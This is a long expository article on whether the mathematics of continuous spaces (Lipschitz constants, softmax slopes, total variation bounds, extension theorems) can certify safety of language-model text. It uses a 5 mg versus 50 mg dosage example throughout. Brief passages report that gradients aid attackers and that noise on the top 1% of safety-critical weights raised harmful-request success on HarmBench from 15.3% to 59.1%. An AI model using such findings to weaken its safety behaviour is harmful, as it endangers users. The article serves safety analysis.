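# Continuous relaxations of discrete language model outputs for risk analysis and safety guarantees

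## Why would anyone treat a language model's text as a point in a continuous space?

A language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on one. Its output is discrete because it is a string of symbols from a fixed list, with no intermediate values between symbols. Much of the mathematics for bounding risk was developed for quantities that vary continuously, such as voltages, positions and pixel brightness, where an engineer can ask what a slightly different input would do. To use that mathematics, an analyst needs to place the text, or the process that generates it, in a continuous space. A *continuous relaxation* does this by replacing a choice among separate items with a point in a space that contains them all.

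Whether methods for continuous spaces legitimately apply to a language model's text depends on which object has become continuous and whose risk the resulting bound covers.

### From scores to text

Language models handle text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. To pick the next token, the network first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. It then computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token $i$ in the vocabulary: $z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where the vector $w_i$ and the number $b_i$ come from training. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities:

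$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the *temperature*, which the operator sets. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The leading token's probability rises to 0.869 at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 0.453 at $T = 2$.

Sampling then works like a wheel of fortune. The program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices as wide as the probabilities, draws a random number, and takes the token whose slice contains it. *Greedy decoding* skips the draw and always takes the most probable token, and sampling approaches it as $T$ falls to zero. Either way the new token joins the text and the whole computation runs again, so the probability of a complete text $y$ after a prompt $x$ is a product:

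$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

These products shrink fast. A text of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9 given the tokens before it, has a probability of about 0.00003. The number of possible texts also grows rapidly with length. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, Hydari and Iqbal count about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ continuations only 20 tokens long. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them, which is the main reason for wanting a space where testing one text gives some information about its neighbours.

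### Putting a number on harm

A medical chatbot might tell a patient to "take 5 mg" or "take 50 mg" of a drug whose proper dose is 5 mg. In some models, these instructions differ in only one token. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* that Llama 3 treats a two-digit number as a single token, while its predecessor Llama 2 splits it. Tenfold errors also happen in hospitals. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* reviews 21 error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit and finds six misplaced decimal points, five of which multiplied an infusion rate by ten. In one case, staff programmed a pump to 0.3 mL/h when the prescription was 0.03 mL/h.

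A *risk function* $r$ gives each finished text a harm score between 0 and 1. Here, $r(\text{take 5 mg}) = 0$ and $r(\text{take 50 mg}) = 1$. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use a stricter version that allows only the values 0 and 1 and counts every continuation of a harmful partial text as harmful. This works for a leaked password but less well for dosage, because "take 50 mg and you could die, so stick to 5" begins with the dangerous instruction and ends as sound advice.

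Nobody has access to $r$ itself, so a *judge*, either a person or another model, supplies the score, and judges make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels on the answers of models under attack, and found the judges on average only slightly better than chance. The labels cover only answers that one judge had scored above 0.5 for harm. This excludes plain refusals, which any judge gets right, so the result overstates the judges' everyday error rate. Still, a bound on a judge's score limits actual harm only to the extent that the judge is accurate.

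One more quantity is needed, the *expected risk* of a prompt:

$$R(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

Suppose the chatbot can give only the two dosage answers and that the logit for "5" exceeds the logit for "50" by 3. At $T = 1$ the dangerous answer has probability 0.047, so the expected risk is 0.047, even though each answer the chatbot writes scores either 0 or 1.

### Distance and the Lipschitz constant

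A *metric* is a rule for measuring distance in which the distance is zero only between a thing and itself, the same in both directions, and never longer than a detour through a third point. One metric for text is edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) proposes it as a proper basis for such work on language models. The edit distance between "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" is 1.

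A function is *continuous* at a point if you can hold its output as close as you like to the value there by holding the input close enough. To keep $x^2$ within 0.1 of 4, it is enough to keep $x$ within 0.02 of 2. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 10$ fails this test at 10, however closely you approach. *Smooth*, in strict usage, means that the function has well-behaved slopes, as $x^2$ has slope 4 at $x = 2$. In work on risk the word often carries a looser sense, that nearby points have similar values. The Lipschitz condition makes the looser sense exact:

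$$|f(a) - f(b)| \le L \cdot d(a, b) \quad \text{for all } a, b$$

The *Lipschitz constant* is the smallest $L$ for which this holds. For $f(x) = 3x$ it is 3, so moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. The function $x^2$ has a Lipschitz constant of 20 from 0 to 10, but it has none on the whole number line. On a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, the constant of a differentiable function is its steepest slope (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*).

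For any two points, $L$ must be at least the difference in value divided by the distance between them. For the dosage pair under edit distance, this minimum is $1/1 = 1$. Even an $L$ of 1 is useless, because it allows a single keystroke to change the risk from one end of its range to the other. In a space where the two instructions are 0.05 apart, $L$ is at least 20.

Yes-or-no judges bring a complication. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a classifier with more than one verdict cannot be Lipschitz, because its output jumps at the boundary between verdicts. Only the numerical score underneath can be. (This holds in a connected space. Isolated texts have no boundary to cross, which is one way in which moving to a continuous space creates problems that text did not have.)

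### What smoothness would buy

The most practical benefit of treating text as continuous is that it provides a gradient, the direction in which a function rises fastest. Without a gradient, finding a more dangerous version of a 20-token text requires trying replacements, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about a million ways to change one token. With a gradient, a single backward pass through the network estimates the effect of every small change at once. Attackers use gradients to find failures, and developers use them to train models to avoid those failures.

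Brau and colleagues observe that testing against a battery of known inputs gives no guarantee about any other input. A known Lipschitz constant lets us extend each test result to nearby points. Suppose a judge with $L = 2$ gives a tested point a harm score of 0.1, and the cut-off for "harmful" is 0.5. Then no point within a distance of $(0.5 - 0.1)/2 = 0.2$ can cross the cut-off, so one test covers a whole ball of untested points. The same article notes that this only shows the verdict is stable throughout the ball, so a verdict that is wrong at the centre is wrong at every other point in it too.

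Analysts also want to know how much a small change to the system, such as a hardware rounding error or light further training, can affect its output. Lipschitz constants help because the constants of successive stages can be multiplied to bound their combined effect. If one stage stretches distances at most twofold and the next at most threefold, together they stretch them at most sixfold. For a network of many layers, this product is usually far above the true constant. The guarantee still holds, but the ball it covers may be too small to contain anything of interest.

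Any function on finitely many points extends to a smooth function on the space around them, as *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) notes, so a finite constant $L$ is easy to obtain. Its usefulness depends on how large $L$ is and whether the distance corresponds to anything an analyst cares about.

### Four places to put the continuity

Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes the whole generation step as one equation. In slightly simplified form:

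$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{W h + b}{T}\right), \qquad h = f_\theta(e_1, \dots, e_t)$$

The matrix $W$ stacks the token vectors $w_i$. The $e$'s are *embeddings*, the vectors that represent the tokens of the text so far, and $\theta$ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Only the input and output tokens are discrete, so an analyst can choose the probabilities $p$, the hidden states and embeddings, or the weights as the continuous variable. The remaining option, which is outside the equation, is to run the finished text through a separate embedding model and use the resulting vector. "The risk of the output" is a different function in each case.

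With the probabilities as the variable, risk is the expected risk from above, $R(p) = \sum_y p(y)\, r(y)$. In the dosage example, this is the probability of "50". If that probability rises from 0.047 to 0.057, the risk rises by only 0.01, even though the consequences of the two texts differ as much as before. The risk changes smoothly because it is an average, but a patient receives a single draw. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing tokens, relies on a related kind of smoothness, in which the value of a continuation changes slowly as the next-token probabilities shift. It tested this by adding small random noise to the embeddings of mathematics, science and coding prompts and measuring the shift in total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. The values did change slowly. However, they were log-likelihoods, which measure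 how probable a text is under the model, and a fluent overdose instruction can have a very high log-likelihood.

Move the continuity back one step, to the hidden state, and the same expected risk becomes a curve. Leaving out the constants $b_i$, the risk in the dosage example is

$$R(h) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{(w_{50} - w_5)\cdot h}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The steepest slope of $\sigma$ is 1/4, a value that Luo and colleagues prove in correcting earlier literature, so the Lipschitz constant of $R$ is at most $\lVert w_{50} - w_5\rVert / 4T$. If the two token vectors are 2 apart, this bound is 0.5 at $T = 1$ and 5 at $T = 0.1$. Greedy decoding has no such bound, because the risk jumps from 0 to 1 when "50" overtakes "5". Lowering the temperature to make a chatbot more predictable therefore also makes its risk less smooth in the hidden state. The logits do not have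 this problem because, as *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes, they are Lipschitz in the model's representation of the context, with a constant equal to the length of the longest token vector. These results cover only a single token, but in a real answer each token affects the next.

Only finitely many input embeddings represent actual tokens, but the network can also process the vectors between them. Marro and colleagues tested such vectors in several pretrained models and found that they carry meanings distinct from those of the tokens on either side. So there is no reason to expect the midpoint of "5" and "50" in a prompt to act like "27", or to have a risk halfway between theirs. No user could type a prompt containing such a vector, but the risk function can still return the expected risk of the ordinary text that follows the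 prompt.

Embedding the finished text comes closest to treating text literally as a point in space. Each text $y$ has a vector $\phi(y)$, and the hope is that $r(y)$ depends smoothly on $\phi(y)$. Nothing is averaged, so a bound would hold for the exact text that the patient reads. *BOReFT* (2026), a method for steering a model towards high-scoring text, assumes that its score is smooth in this way. In one of its tasks, the word-guessing game Semantle, the assumption holds with $L = 1$ by construction, because the score is the similarity between the guess and a hidden target in the same embedding. Harm is not defined by an embedding, and the assumption looks doubtful for dosages. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions with two candidate answers that differed only in a number. The models placed the right answer closer to the question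 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found that two of the most downloaded models place "2.5 meters" nearer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". This is apparently because the strings look alike, as "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" also do.

The last option is to vary the weights. Risk is then $R(\theta)$, the expected risk over a collection of prompts, and a small step gives a slightly different model. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) study expected safety instead of risk, scoring each response by a judge's probability that it is safe. Sampling makes the gradient hard to compute, because a tiny change in $\theta$ does not change the score of a text already drawn. They therefore use Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces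 the drawn token with a blend of tokens, and then rank the weights by how strongly each affects safety. Adding random noise to the top 1% of weights in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model raised the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard test set, from 15.3% to 59.1%. Adding the same noise to a randomly chosen 1% raised it only to 15.6%. A Lipschitz constant for the weights has to allow for the worst direction, so one large enough to cover the first result would greatly overestimate the change in the second.

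## Can every risk function on text be made Lipschitz?

Any risk function on finitely many texts has a Lipschitz constant, as long as no two texts sit at the same point. The proof is short and needs no fact about language. Put the texts at distinct points of a metric space. Let $\rho$ be the gap between the highest and the lowest risk, and $\delta$ the smallest distance between two texts. Finitely many pairs always have a smallest distance, and it is above zero because the points are distinct. For any two different texts $a$ and $b$,

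$$|r(a) - r(b)| \;\le\; \rho \;=\; \frac{\rho}{\delta}\,\delta \;\le\; \frac{\rho}{\delta}\, d(a,b).$$

So $L$ is at most $\rho/\delta$, or $1/\delta$ when risk runs from 0 to 1.

Whether a Lipschitz constant $L$ exists can depend on whether the set of texts is finite. A model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit can write only finitely many texts. Without the length limit, an embedding could put a safe text at 2 and a dangerous one at 2½, the next pair at 3 and 3⅓, then 4 and 4¼, and so on. The distance within each pair shrinks towards zero while the difference in risk stays at 1, so no $L$ is large enough for every pair.

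The value $\rho/\delta$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The exact constant is the largest ratio $|r(a)-r(b)|/d(a,b)$ over all pairs of texts, which for a yes-or-no risk function is 1 divided by the distance between the closest safe and dangerous texts. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) bases an argument about image classifiers on this kind of distance. If pictures of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, rounding a function with local constant $1/r$ classifies every picture correctly and gives the same answer for any input within $r$ of that picture. This result suits pictures, because turning a cat into a dog requires changing many pixels, but adding a single zero can make a safe text dangerous.

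### Filling in the space between texts

So far the risk function has values only at the texts. Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026), in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer*, use a classical result, the McShane–Whitney theorem, to extend such a function to every other point without raising its constant. (They apply it to forecasts for pig farms.) There are two versions of the formula:

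$$f_{\text{low}}(x) = \max_a \{\, r(a) - L\, d(x,a) \,\}, \qquad f_{\text{up}}(x) = \min_a \{\, r(a) + L\, d(x,a) \,\}$$

We can picture the upper one as a set of cones, one standing on its tip at each text $a$, with the tip at height $r(a)$ and sides that rise with slope $L$. The value at $x$ is the height of the lowest cone there. Each cone has Lipschitz constant $L$ by the triangle inequality, and taking the lowest of them does not increase the constant. At a text $b$, its own cone has height $r(b)$, and every other cone has height $r(a) + L\,d(b,a)$, which is at least $r(b)$ because $r$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ on the texts. So the formula returns the original risks. We can cap values above 1 at 1 without increasing the constant, as *Weak limits of quasiminimizing sequences* (2020) notes for bounded functions in general.

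Suppose an embedding puts the two dosage instructions on a line, with "take 5 mg" at 0 and "take 50 mg" at 0.02. The smallest possible Lipschitz constant is $1/0.02 = 50$. With $L = 50$, both formulas give a risk of $50x$ at each point $x$ between the two instructions, so the midpoint gets a risk of 0.5. Nobody has measured a risk at the midpoint, and there may be no text there. The value comes from requiring the function to rise from 0 to 1 without exceeding the allowed slope.

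The values given by the two formulas quickly diverge away from the known texts. Any other extension with the same $L$ lies between them, and Sanjuan and colleagues bound the gap by $2L$ times the distance to the nearest known point. At −0.01, on the far side of the safe text, the risk can be anything from 0 to 0.5. At −0.02 it can be anything from 0 to 1, so the known risks and the constant don't constrain it at all.

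The Tietze extension theorem is more general than McShane–Whitney, but it doesn't limit the slope of the extension. It extends any continuous function from a closed subset of a metric space to the whole space, keeping the function's bounds, and it also applies to some spaces that have no metric. The infinite series of pairs above has no Lipschitz constant, but Tietze's theorem still gives a continuous risk function through all of its points. For finitely many texts in a metric space, McShane–Whitney already gives a continuous extension with a Lipschitz constant. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi et al., 2026) uses both theorems to extend a finite set of test results to the continuous surface that its impossibility proof needs.

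### Two texts at one point

The argument fails if an embedding $\phi$ maps two texts $a$ and $b$ with different risks to the same vector. The Lipschitz condition then requires $|r(a) - r(b)| \le L \cdot 0 = 0$, which is false for every $L$. Risk also cannot be a continuous function of the vector, or any function of it, because one vector would need two values.

This happens in ordinary use because every embedding model has a maximum input length, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) warns that such models discard any text beyond it without notice. Suppose a hospital letter of 600 tokens ends with the dose, and the model processes only the first 512. Two letters that differ only in the dose, 5 mg or 50 mg, then get identical vectors. Operators may not know where the cutoff is. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging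 Face, luciancap001 asks why a sentence encoder's documentation gives a limit of 256 word pieces while its software accepts 512.

A language model's hidden states separate texts much better. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. For two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their states is an analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. At least one choice of weights separates the two prompts, which rules out the first case. Randomly drawn weights therefore separate them with probability one, and the paper shows that training by gradient descent preserves this. An engineer could still force a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding vector. A search over 100,000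 prompts, or about five billion pairs, found no collisions.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded the hidden states of Llama 3 and Qwen models to 4 bits and found a few collisions, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding to 8 bits produced none.

Distinct vectors can also be very close together. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance Nikolaou and colleagues measured between prompts' vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. For a risk function on those prompts, the finite-set argument gives an upper bound on $L$ of 1,000 after the first layer and about 1.6 after the last. The prompts and their risks are the same in both cases, so the constant means little by itself. Multiplying every vector by ten would divide $L$ by ten without improving safety.

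### What the free constant certifies

The Lipschitz assumption is weak because almost any embedding of finitely many texts satisfies it for some $L$. *HalluGuard* (2026), for example, gives a bound on the risk of false statements that assumes a text encoder is Lipschitz in edit distance. Different strings are at least 1 apart in edit distance, and two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. So every encoder that outputs vectors of length 1 meets the assumption with $L = 2$, including one that assigns its vectors at random.

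The constant $L = 1/\delta$ from the finite-set argument is too large to certify any untested text. Suppose a tested text has risk 0 and the cut-off for "harmful" is 0.5. The certified ball around that text has radius $0.5/L = 0.5\,\delta$. Since $\delta$ is the smallest distance between any two texts, the ball contains no other text. An analyst needs a smaller $L$ to cover even one untested text, and that requires information about risk that the finite-set argument does not provide.

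In the dosage example, $L$ is at least 50, so the certified radius around "take 5 mg" is at most $0.5/50 = 0.01$. The dangerous instruction is 0.02 away and falls outside the ball, as it must for the certificate to be valid. But a harmless rewording 0.015 away is also excluded. Because the same $L$ applies everywhere, this one pair of texts also limits the radius around every other tested text to at most 0.01, which excludes any harmless text farther away.

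Rescaling the score does not increase the certified radius. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that, under a mild condition that any finite set of texts meets, every binary classifier is the sign of some function with Lipschitz constant 1. For the dosage pair, $x - 0.01$ is such a function because it is negative at the safe text, positive at the dangerous one, and has slope 1. Its value at the safe text is only 0.01 below the cut-off, so the certified radius is still 0.01.

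One could also lower $L$ by accepting inexact scores. Sanjuan and colleagues do this by choosing fitted values that balance closeness to the data against a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. This makes sense for farm records, where a reading very different from its neighbours may well be noise. In the dosage case, however, the outlying score belongs to the overdose. If we hold $L$ at 10, the scores of the two instructions can differ by at most 0.2, so at least one score must be wrong by 0.4 or more.

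Computing $L$ exactly would require scoring every text, which would make a certificate unnecessary. Scoring a sample gives the largest ratio in that sample, which can rise but not fall as more texts are added. Bhatt and colleagues estimated the constant for GPT-3.5 Turbo this way on a two-dimensional map of prompting styles. A run that filled 9 cells of the map gave 11.44, and a run that filled 82 gave 23.63. An estimate from too few points is too low, which is dangerous because a smaller $L$ gives a larger certified ball.

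Some papers acknowledge this gap. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) bounds the change in a model's rate of unsafe answers by $L$ times the distance its weights have moved. The paper does not estimate $L$, and it states that $L$ may be large and that the result is not a safety certificate.

### Why a decoder has to jump

People can't read a point in the vector space until a *decoder* turns it into text, for instance by picking the text with the nearest embedding. Every decoder that can produce more than one text is discontinuous somewhere.

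The proof needs two definitions. A set is open if every point in it has some room to move in all directions without leaving the set. A space is *connected* if it cannot be divided into two non-empty open sets that do not overlap. Ordinary space of any dimension is connected, and so is any ball in it. In a discrete set, such as the set of all texts, every subset is open because no text has others arbitrarily close to it.

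Let $D$ be a continuous map from a connected space to a discrete set. Choose a text $y$ that $D$ produces. Let $A$ be the set of vectors that decode to $y$, and $B$ the set of vectors that decode to anything else. Both $\{y\}$ and its complement are open in the discrete set, and the preimage of an open set under a continuous map is open, so $A$ and $B$ are open. They do not overlap, and together they fill the space. Since $A$ is not empty, connectedness forces $B$ to be empty, so $D$ produces $y$ everywhere. A decoder with two or more outputs therefore cannot be continuous. Sampling does not avoid this, because once we fix the random numbers, the text is again a function of the vector and the same argument applies.

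A smooth score $f$ on the vectors therefore cannot match the risk of the decoded text, $r(D(v))$, wherever decoding jumps from a safe text to a dangerous one. Two vectors on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close, so $f$ takes nearly the same value at both, while the true risks are 0 and 1. The score must be wrong by about 0.5 or more at one of them. In the dosage example with nearest-text decoding, $f$ rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the actual risk is 0 up to the midpoint and 1 beyond it. Vectors at 0.0099 and 0.0101 score 0.495 and 0.505, but the first decodes to the safe dose and the second to a tenfold overdose.

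Suppose an analyst has proved $f(v) < 0.5$ throughout some ball. Because the ball is connected, either every vector in it decodes to the same text, and the certificate covers only that text, or the ball contains a jump where the decoded text changes. In the second case, the bound on $f$ applies to the text a reader sees only if someone has also shown that the texts on the far side of the jump are safe. *BarrierSteer* (2026), a method that steers a model's hidden states into a region it has learned to treat as safe, disclaims a worst-case guarantee partly for a similar reason: a state that looks safe can still decode to unsafe text.

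### Choosing the distance

Anyone can compute edit distance, and different texts are always at least one edit apart, so every risk function has $L \le 1$ under it. But a certificate covers a single-character change only if $L$ is below 0.5, which the dosage pair rules out. Edit distance also ignores meaning. Deng and colleagues give the example of clinical notes that record a normal blood pressure of 120/80 or a dangerous one of 180/110, which are only three edits apart. Changing "Arm" to its medical synonym "Upper extremity" takes 13.

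Token-embedding distance represents each token by its vector and compares two texts position by position. Swapping "5" for "50" moves the text by the same distance in a prescription as in a page reference, although only the change to the prescription could hurt someone. Inserting a word is worse because it shifts every later token and can make two nearly identical texts look far apart. Hidden states take context into account, but Von Strauss found that in the most compressed pairs, they move less per changed token as prompts get longer. If one of those changes alters the risk, a longer prompt therefore needs a larger Lipschitz constant $L$.

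Sentence embeddings largely capture topic, but they can miss other parts of meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the usual scale of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic and ignores negation. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compares three embedding functions on phrases from medical reports, where a similarity of 1 means the same direction. "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" score 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. "Arm" and "Upper extremity" score 0.41, 0.58 and 0.90, so all three functions put the opposites closer together than the synonyms. For vectors of length 1, a similarity of 0.96 is a distance of $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.96} \approx 0.28$. If one of the two tumour phrases is safe to report to a patient and the other is not, $L$ is at least 3.5. For numbers, sentence embeddings may also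 have the same faults as edit distance, given the influence of spelling that Opitz and Michail found.

Any risk function $r$ is Lipschitz with constant 1 if we define the distance between two texts as their difference in risk, $d(a,b) = |r(a) - r(b)|$. This distance is only a *pseudometric*, because different texts of equal risk are at distance zero. Adding edit distance makes it a true metric and keeps the constant at most 1. But the claim is then circular. To check whether an untested text lies within 0.4 of a tested one, the analyst must already know the untested text's risk, which the certificate was meant to supply.

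A learned metric is a more defensible version of this idea. Sanjuan and colleagues give each coordinate of their data a weight and choose the weights that best predict past outcomes. One could do the same with texts that a judge has already scored, stretching the directions in which risk changes and shrinking the others. This removes the circularity, because the resulting distance can be computed for a new text without knowing its risk. But it also removes the guarantee that the circular definition provided, because $L$ is small by construction only on the texts used for fitting, and a new text can still be 0.02 away from one with the opposite risk.

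## Is risk already smooth in the model's probabilities?

Because expected risk is an average of harm scores, we can bound how much it changes without an embedding or any distance between texts. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two distributions over finished texts, for instance from the same chatbot before and after an update. Their expected risks differ by

$$R(P) - R(Q) = \sum_y \big(P(y) - Q(y)\big)\, r(y).$$

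Only texts that are more probable under $P$ contribute positive terms. Since $r$ is at most 1, these terms add up to at most the extra probability that $P$ gives those texts, which is the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the same limit in the other direction, so

$$|R(P) - R(Q)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

No smaller bound holds for every risk function, because $r$ could be 1 on exactly the texts that are more likely under $P$ and 0 on the rest. The inequality holds for any judge that gives scores between 0 and 1, even at random.

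The bound is weak for rare harms because it limits the difference between two risks and not their ratio. Suppose a chatbot recommends an overdose once in a million answers. An update that moves its distribution by 0.01 could raise that rate to just over one in a hundred, about ten thousand times higher. (Bounds on probability ratios, which come later, avoid this problem.)

### Small differences add up over a long answer

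Nobody can compute the total variation distance between two distributions over whole texts, because there are far too many texts. Analysts usually know only how far apart the next-token distributions are. Suppose this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ after any given beginning. We can then link the random draws of the two models so that they pick the same token with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. While the two texts still match, the same is true at the next step, so after $n$ tokens they are identical with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The total variation distance can't exceed the probability that they differ:

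$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this limit is about 0.63. Two models can reach it if one always completes its refusal and the other has a 0.001 chance at each token of breaking off and giving the dangerous instruction. Over 1,000 tokens, the risk is 0 for the first model and 0.63 for the second. For the difference to stay within 0.01 over the same length, $\varepsilon$ has to be about 0.00001.

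Differences between common tokens add up much more slowly. We can see this with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average, over draws from one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other's. The divergences of successive tokens add up to that of the whole text, and Pinsker's inequality gives $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Suppose every step is a choice between two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 in one model and 0.501 and 0.499 in the other. The total variation distance per token is again 0.001. But the divergence is only 0.000002 per token, or 0.002 over 1,000 tokens, so the total variation distance for the whole text is at most 0.032. The worse case comes up more often in safety work, because a well-behaved model gives dangerous tokens almost no probability and a slightly altered one may give them more.

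### Temperature sets the slope

Next-token probabilities change when the logits change, and the temperature determines by how much. The slopes of the softmax form the matrix $\frac{1}{T}(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)$. Its steepest slope is the largest value, over all vectors $v$ of length 1, of

$$\frac{1}{T}\, v^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)\, v = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathrm{Var}_{i \sim p}[v_i],$$

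where the variance is that of the entry $v_i$ when we draw the token $i$ from $p$. Luo and colleagues use this identity for a short proof. Two entries of a vector of length 1 differ by at most $\sqrt{2}$, and a quantity confined to an interval of width $w$ has variance at most $w^2/4$. The variance is therefore at most 1/2, and the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/(2T)$. This is 0.5 at $T = 1$, 5 at $T = 0.1$ and 50 at $T = 0.01$, and it grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero.

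Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves the same constant, 1/2, for a family of distance measures that includes straight-line distance and the sum of the coordinate differences. Many earlier papers had used a constant of 1. Nair also shows that no smaller constant works, using an example of ten logits in which two are tied at 0 and the rest are at −20. Separating the tied pair with a change of 0.0001 moves the probabilities by 0.49999995 times that amount. The softmax is thus most sensitive when two tokens are tied and no other is plausible, as when a chatbot splits its probability evenly between "5" and "50".

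Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, extend the argument from the logits to the hidden state. They assume that the vector of logits is Lipschitz in the hidden state $h$ with constant $L_z$, and prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) \le \frac{L_z^2}{4T^2}\, \lVert h - h' \rVert^2.$$

The proof starts from the function $\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$, whose partial derivatives are the softmax probabilities. The KL divergence between two softmax distributions equals the error from replacing this function by its tangent. The function's Hessian is again $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, so its curvature is at most 1/2 in any direction, and the error is at most a quarter of the squared distance between the logits. Dividing the logits by $T$ divides this bound by $T^2$.

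Halving the temperature therefore quadruples this bound. The bound on the change in risk only doubles, because Pinsker's inequality takes a square root and gives $L_z \lVert h - h' \rVert / (2\sqrt{2}\,T)$. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* has a related bound that grows linearly with the distance at a rate of $2L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of a single logit, plus four times the error allowed in each logit. When the logits are exact and the distance is very small, the bound that uses the squared distance is tighter.

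Nguyen and Zhu propose the worst-case divergence as a measure of safety. They tested it on two small models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M, by altering the input embeddings of sentences that end in "because it is" and recording which adjective was then most likely to come next. In GPT-2, the alterations changed "open" to "closed" for a laboratory and a restaurant, and "open" to "unlocked" for a gate. The gate example barely changes the meaning, but the divergence doesn't measure meaning. It can therefore be large without any harm, although a small divergence does limit the change in risk for that one token, whatever the judge.

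### Greedy decoding turns rounding errors into different text

Under greedy decoding, the risk of a prompt is the score of a single text, and it can jump whenever the two leading logits cross at any point in that text. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* makes the same distinction for further training, where the rate of unsafe answers is smooth in the weights under sampling, wherever the token probabilities are smooth, but not under greedy decoding. The paper's Lipschitz bound on that rate therefore applies only to sampling, and its experiments do not estimate the bound's constants.

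The risk can also jump under sampling, because many systems cut off unlikely tokens before drawing one. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Suppose $p = 0.9$ and there are only two tokens. If the more likely one has probability 0.901, the program discards the other. If it has probability 0.899, the program keeps both. When the less likely token is the overdose, this shift of 0.002 in the model's probabilities raises the risk from 0 to 0.101.

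Logits cross in everyday use without anyone changing the prompt or the model. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. That order can change with the number of requests a server processes together. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt greedily through Qwen3-8B. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the answer diverged from the original at token 58, while batches of 32 and 128 gave the original answer.

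Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, measured how often this happens in a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, using the common 16-bit number format bfloat16. They generated 128 tokens greedily for each of 150 prompts. Processing prompts in batches of four changed 69% of the outputs, and padding the prompts to a standard length changed 68%. Checking several guessed tokens in one pass, a common way to speed up generation, changed 60%. Repeating the original calculation exactly changed none of the 60 outputs they reran. Whenever an output changed, the first different token came at a position where the top two logits were at most 0.375 apart. About 11% of all positions had a gap that small.

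A flip at any single token is rare, but the chance of at least one flip grows with the length of the answer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a half-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to 256 mathematics questions when run one at a time and in batches of 32. They found 197 flips in about 30,000 steps, or roughly 0.65% per token. The answers averaged 119 tokens, so the formula for accumulated differences gives an expected share of differing answers of $1 - 0.9935^{119} \approx 0.54$, close to the observed 53.8%.

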